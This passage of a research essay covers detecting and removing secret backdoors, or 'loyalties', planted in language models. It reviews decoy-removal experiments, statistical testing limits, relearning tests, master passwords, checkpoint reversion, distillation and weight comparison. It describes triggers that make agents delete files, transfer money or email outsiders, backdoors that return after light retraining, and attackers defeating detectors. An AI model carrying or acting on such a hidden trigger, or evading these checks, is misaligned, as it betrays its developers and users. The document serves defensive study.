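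The blue team should settle its procedure before the test. Forethought's note proposes a contest in which the blue team's methods stay frozen while the red team looks for an attack that beats them. That attack then stays frozen while the blue team improves its methods. Passwords used to make those improvements can't serve as the final test, so the red team would have to plant new ones. The red team should put each password in a separate copy of the model. Planting eight in one model, as Bouger and colleagues did, takes less work because each removal gives seven results, but all seven come from the same training run, so the removals may succeed or fail together.

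Huang and colleagues came closest to such a test. They gave Qwen3-8B agents backdoors that made them delete files, transfer money or email an outsider when they came across, for example, a certain city, a range of internet addresses or very formal language. They then planted and removed a decoy backdoor, using neither the hidden trigger nor the hidden action. When the removal examples showed the agent carrying on with the user's task, the hidden backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When they showed the agent pointing out the decoy trigger and declining the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18.

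The red team has to look for more than the behaviour it planted. In 19 of Huang and colleagues' experiments, planting the decoy made the hidden trigger set off the decoy's action instead of the original one. A red team that counted only the original action would have wrongly recorded the removal as a success.

The choice of passwords also affects the result. When the hidden trigger and the decoy were of the same type, such as two place names, the hidden backdoor never survived the planting step intact, but it did survive in 15 experiments where the types differed. A red team that plants random strings because the blue team's decoys are random strings will probably overestimate how well the training removes backdoors.

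### How many prompts and how many passwords

Suppose a password still works with probability p on each prompt. The chance that it never works in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the 99 prompts that Iwahana and colleagues used, p is 0.0298, or about 3%.

Testing more prompts lowers the upper limit on the attack success rate only if the prompts differ in ways that could affect the result. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, found no successful attacks in 1,000 prompts after removing a backdoor, and put the upper limit at 0.38%. But their prompts were 50 instructions with 20 different endings each. If the endings made no difference, the 1,000 prompts would count as only 50 independent tests, and the limit would be 5.8%.

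The same formula applies to passwords, where p is the share of passwords that the procedure fails to remove and n is the number of hidden passwords tested.

| Hidden passwords, all removed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate per password |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Trying each of ten passwords on thousands of prompts would measure those ten very precisely but would not lower this limit, and the procedure could still fail on a quarter of all passwords. If one of 59 passwords still works, the limit rises to about 8%, and the red team would need to test 93 passwords and find only one that still works to get back below 5%. Huang and colleagues' 21 successes in 22 are compatible with a failure rate of 20%.

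Using 59 copies is practical for a small model. Iwahana and colleagues planted and removed a decoy in about eight minutes, so 59 runs would take about eight hours on one graphics processor, not counting the red team's own training. A company with a frontier model might have to rehearse on a smaller one and hope that the results carry over.

All these limits assume that the engineer's password is like the planted ones, as if all had been drawn at random from the same pool, and there are good reasons to doubt this. The engineer may have poisoned a full training run months ago, and the model may have had much other training since, whereas the red team adds its backdoors quickly at the end. The red team would also find it hard to copy an open-ended loyalty, and copying 59 would be harder still, since Lamerton and Roger needed 60,000 conversations for one. And an attacker who expects the rehearsal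 can choose something the red team would not think of.

The company can at least include its doubt in the calculation. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the engineer's backdoor is of a kind the red team did not plant, and assumes the worst about that kind. After 59 successes, its limit on the chance of failure is

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 5% = 33.5%.

Planting more passwords of the same kinds could never bring this figure below 30%, so the red team would do better to vary the triggers, the hidden behaviours and the ways of planting them.

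### Damage, refusals and leftover decoys

The company should compare the cleaned model with the original on a large number of ordinary tasks. If both models would solve about 70% of tasks in the long run, a test with 99 tasks per model will often show a gap of six or seven percentage points by chance alone. That is larger than the average loss of about four points that Huang and colleagues measured in runs where the agent simply did its task. Reliably detecting a drop of two points would take roughly 8,000 tasks per model, or fewer if both models attempt the same ones.

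The company should also check for excessive refusals by putting unfamiliar strings in harmless requests. If it trained the model to point out suspicious triggers, it should count false alarms.

Leftover decoys are the easiest problem to check for, because the company knows their passwords. In 3 of Huang and colleagues' 40 removal runs, the decoy still worked 1% to 2% of the time. A company could test each decoy on 3,000 varied prompts. If a decoy never worked, the company could be about 95% confident that it works less than 0.1% of the time on similar prompts. The company should repeat the test after any later training, and keep the list of decoys secret in case one comes back.

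### Retraining as a test of erasure

A success rate of zero can mean that the training erased the backdoor, or that it suppressed the behaviour and left most of the underlying mechanism in place. To tell which, researchers briefly retrain the cleaned model on a few examples of the hidden behaviour, and do the same with a model that never had the backdoor. If the cleaned model learns faster, some of the backdoor remained. This relearning test requires the password, so the company can run it for the red team's passwords but not for the engineer's.

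Fu and Gao ran it on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They used LoRA to plant a backdoor that made the model write a malicious command when a prompt contained the comment "/* cf_debug_mode */". They then edited the LoRA weights until the backdoor stopped working, and retrained the model on five poisoned examples.

| Starting model | Loss in first pass | Success rate after one pass | After two passes |
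|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, then edited | 0.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Never backdoored | 2.27 | 0% | 100% |
| Backdoored, then returned to its original weights | 2.27 | 0% | 100% |
| Trained only on 1,000 harmless examples | 3.02 | 0% | 42% |

The edited model had looked clean, but one pass of training on five examples fully restored the backdoor. With most of the other weight-editing methods compared, the backdoor worked 92% to 100% of the time after one pass. A model returned to its original weights relearned the backdoor no faster than one that had never had it. The timing of the test matters because even the model that had never had a backdoor learned one by the second pass, so a company that tested only then would have seen no difference between the models.

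Training on the real trigger seems to remove more of a backdoor than other methods do. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, retrained image classifiers after several removal methods. With two of the best methods, the backdoor's success rate returned to about 82% and 85% on average, but it stayed low in classifiers that had trained on the real trigger with correct labels. Decoy training uses the wrong trigger, and there seem to be no published tests of whether models cleaned that way relearn the backdoor. A suppressed backdoor is a danger even if nobody retrains the model, because Min, Qin and colleagues also revived backdoors by slightly altering the input images. In vision-language models, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that backdoors suppressed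 by pruning came back after training on as few as 50 poisoned samples. They returned more slowly when the defence had removed the directions in the weights that the backdoor used.

Research on unlearning, which tries to make models forget dangerous or private knowledge, has found the same weakness. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a model to answer almost exactly like one that had never learned the unwanted ability, but it still relearned that ability much faster than the other model learned it. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), retraining a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts brought back many of the others. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that researchers had edited out of a model returned within one to three training steps.

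The company will not retrain its model on examples of disloyalty, so it matters more whether harmless training can revive a backdoor. Unlearning studies conflict on this. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can restore forgotten content, and attributes this largely to similar syntax. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few relevant samples restored the knowledge but irrelevant ones did not, and *Probe-Geometry Alignment* found that an edit survived training on background text. Further training on code and access reports might therefore be riskier for the engineer's model than training on poetry. The red team should retry its passwords after the last round of training, on the version the company will use.

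### A master password

If doubts remain, the company could leave the hidden password in the model and try to overrule it. Davidson suggests planting ten passwords that trigger bad behaviour and then a master password that overrides them. For a task x with good answer y, bad answer b, planted password kᵢ and master password m, the training would minimise

−average of log p(b | x + kᵢ, θ) − average of log p(y | m + x + kᵢ, θ).

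The model would learn to misbehave when it sees one of the ten passwords alone and to behave well when the master password, m, is also present. The company would then put m in the context of every deployed instance and hope that it also overrides the secret password, q7RmX2vKe9Tz.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the nearest thing to this in *P2P*, which assumes that a company has to fine-tune a model on data that may contain a backdoor. Suppose the task is to label film reviews 0 for negative or 1 for positive, and the attacker's trigger makes the model answer 0. The company adds a harmless trigger of its own to 20% to 30% of the examples and changes their labels to 2 for negative and 3 for positive. After training, it adds its trigger to every review and reads 2 as negative and 3 as positive. The attacker's examples taught the model to answer 0, which is no longer one of the permitted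 answers. For tasks with written answers, the company's trigger instead makes the model add a fixed prefix to its answer.

Without this defence, the attacks in the main tests worked between 85% and 100% of the time. With it, success rates fell to 2% or less for news classification and below 1% for maths problems, but stayed as high as 20% for customer reviews. Accuracy on clean inputs usually changed by less than three percentage points.

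This only modestly supports using a master password. In classification, much of the protection may come from changing the labels, and loyalty to a director has no label to change. Zhao and colleagues also did not train their trigger to override other passwords, and they applied it during the suspect fine-tuning, not to a finished model. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, a similar defensive trigger left the hidden one working about a third of the time.

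A master password also has to be in every input, which Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation of their trigger. An engineer who can add a string to the system prompt may also be able to delete one, so the company would need firm control over prompts. The red team could measure how well the master password works by testing its hidden passwords with and without the master password, including in long files where the two passwords are far apart.

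### An earlier checkpoint or a fresh model

Going back to a trusted checkpoint is more dependable, as Fu and Gao's result for the original weights suggests. The company needs an unaltered copy from before the attack, and clean data to repeat the training that followed. It also has to decide how far back to go. According to *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post, an attacker would probably manage only basic backdoors during pretraining, because it is hard to see what the model is learning at that stage. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining is therefore less likely to contain a sophisticated loyalty. It could still contain a simple password that removes the model's safeguards, and a few hundred documents may be enough to plant one.

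If the company has no trusted checkpoint, it could distill the suspect model, which means training a new model to imitate it. Lee and colleagues suppressed an unwanted ability in a model, such as multiplication or understanding Korean, then trained a new model from random weights to copy its outputs. The new model kept the wanted abilities, and in some cases it relearned the unwanted one almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the relevant data.

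Full distillation is expensive because it trains a whole model. A cheaper version damages the old weights θ instead of discarding them:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. Training then repairs the damaged model by having it imitate the suppressed one. At its strongest setting, this was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing power. However, the main experiments used models of about 100 million parameters, and they concerned abilities, not backdoors.

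Distillation might work well against a secret password. A model with random weights has no loyalty and can only pick it up from the suspect model's answers. If the texts used for distillation never contain the password, those answers should be the same as an honest model's. The company would have to choose texts the engineer could not have edited, since a few files containing q7RmX2vKe9Tz could pass the loyalty on. A version that takes less compute keeps part of the old weights, so it offers less assurance.

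Davidson also suggests using a smaller distilled model as an alarm. The company would run both models on the same input and measure how far apart their predictions are, using

D = sum over possible next words w of p(w) · log[p(w)/q(w)],

where p and q are the probabilities that the suspect and distilled models give to w. D should jump when the password appears, though a subtle favour to the director might change too few words to stand out.

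### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

A trusted copy is useful even if the company does not want to revert to it, because the company can compare the current model's weights with it. Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without any training, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Such an edit is noticeable in a comparison because it changes a few weights a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. The comparison would be less useful against an engineer who poisoned the training data, since the loyalty would then be part of a broad change.

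A more elaborate comparison can sometimes reveal part of the password. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracted a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and measured how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Khilar then compared each token's score s with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

z = (s − average clean score) / (standard deviation of clean scores).

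In a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" had the highest z out of 49,152. The method found a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in models with fewer than 500 million parameters. It would probably struggle with q7RmX2vKe9Tz, because a tokeniser would split a random string almost entirely into short fragments, which the method discards. An attacker who trained against the score also defeated it without weakening the backdoor. Scale is another problem. Khilar reports that TrojAI, a US government research programme, concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

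### Tracked data and limited permissions

Plan A requires a record of training data that existed before the attack, so for most companies the plan is a way to protect the next model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend filters for poisoned content, auditable records, access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats. *Secretly Loyal AIs* adds that several people should have to approve critical updates. Davidson would also treat data created midway through training with extra caution, because an attacker with access to the unfinished model could tailor harmless-looking examples to it.

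Meanwhile, the company can limit what the suspect model can do. Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting their network access, and having a person approve any action that runs commands or changes permissions. In the engineer's case, that last rule would require a person's approval before the model could give the director unauthorized access.

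The right response depends mostly on what the company knows and what it has kept.

| What the company knows or has | What it should do | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The exact password | Train the model to behave normally with it in tasks where the loyalty could act, then run a relearning test | There may be a second password |
| A complete record of the training data | Search for the poisoned examples and retrain without them | Some of the poison may look harmless |
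| The date of the attack and a trusted checkpoint from before it | Return to the checkpoint and repeat the later training on clean data | Pretraining may have left an older backdoor |
| The likely behaviour, but no password, record or checkpoint | Train out decoys in matching tasks, test with at least 59 varied hidden passwords, and limit permissions | The real password may be unlike the planted ones |
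| Neither the behaviour nor the password, and no record or checkpoint | Distil into a fresh model on text the attacker could not edit, and limit permissions until it is ready | Nobody has shown that this removes a secret loyalty |
| A hidden password that survives removal or returns faster than in a clean model | Treat the suspect model as still disloyal, keep it away from AI development, and replace it | The replacement needs the same tests |
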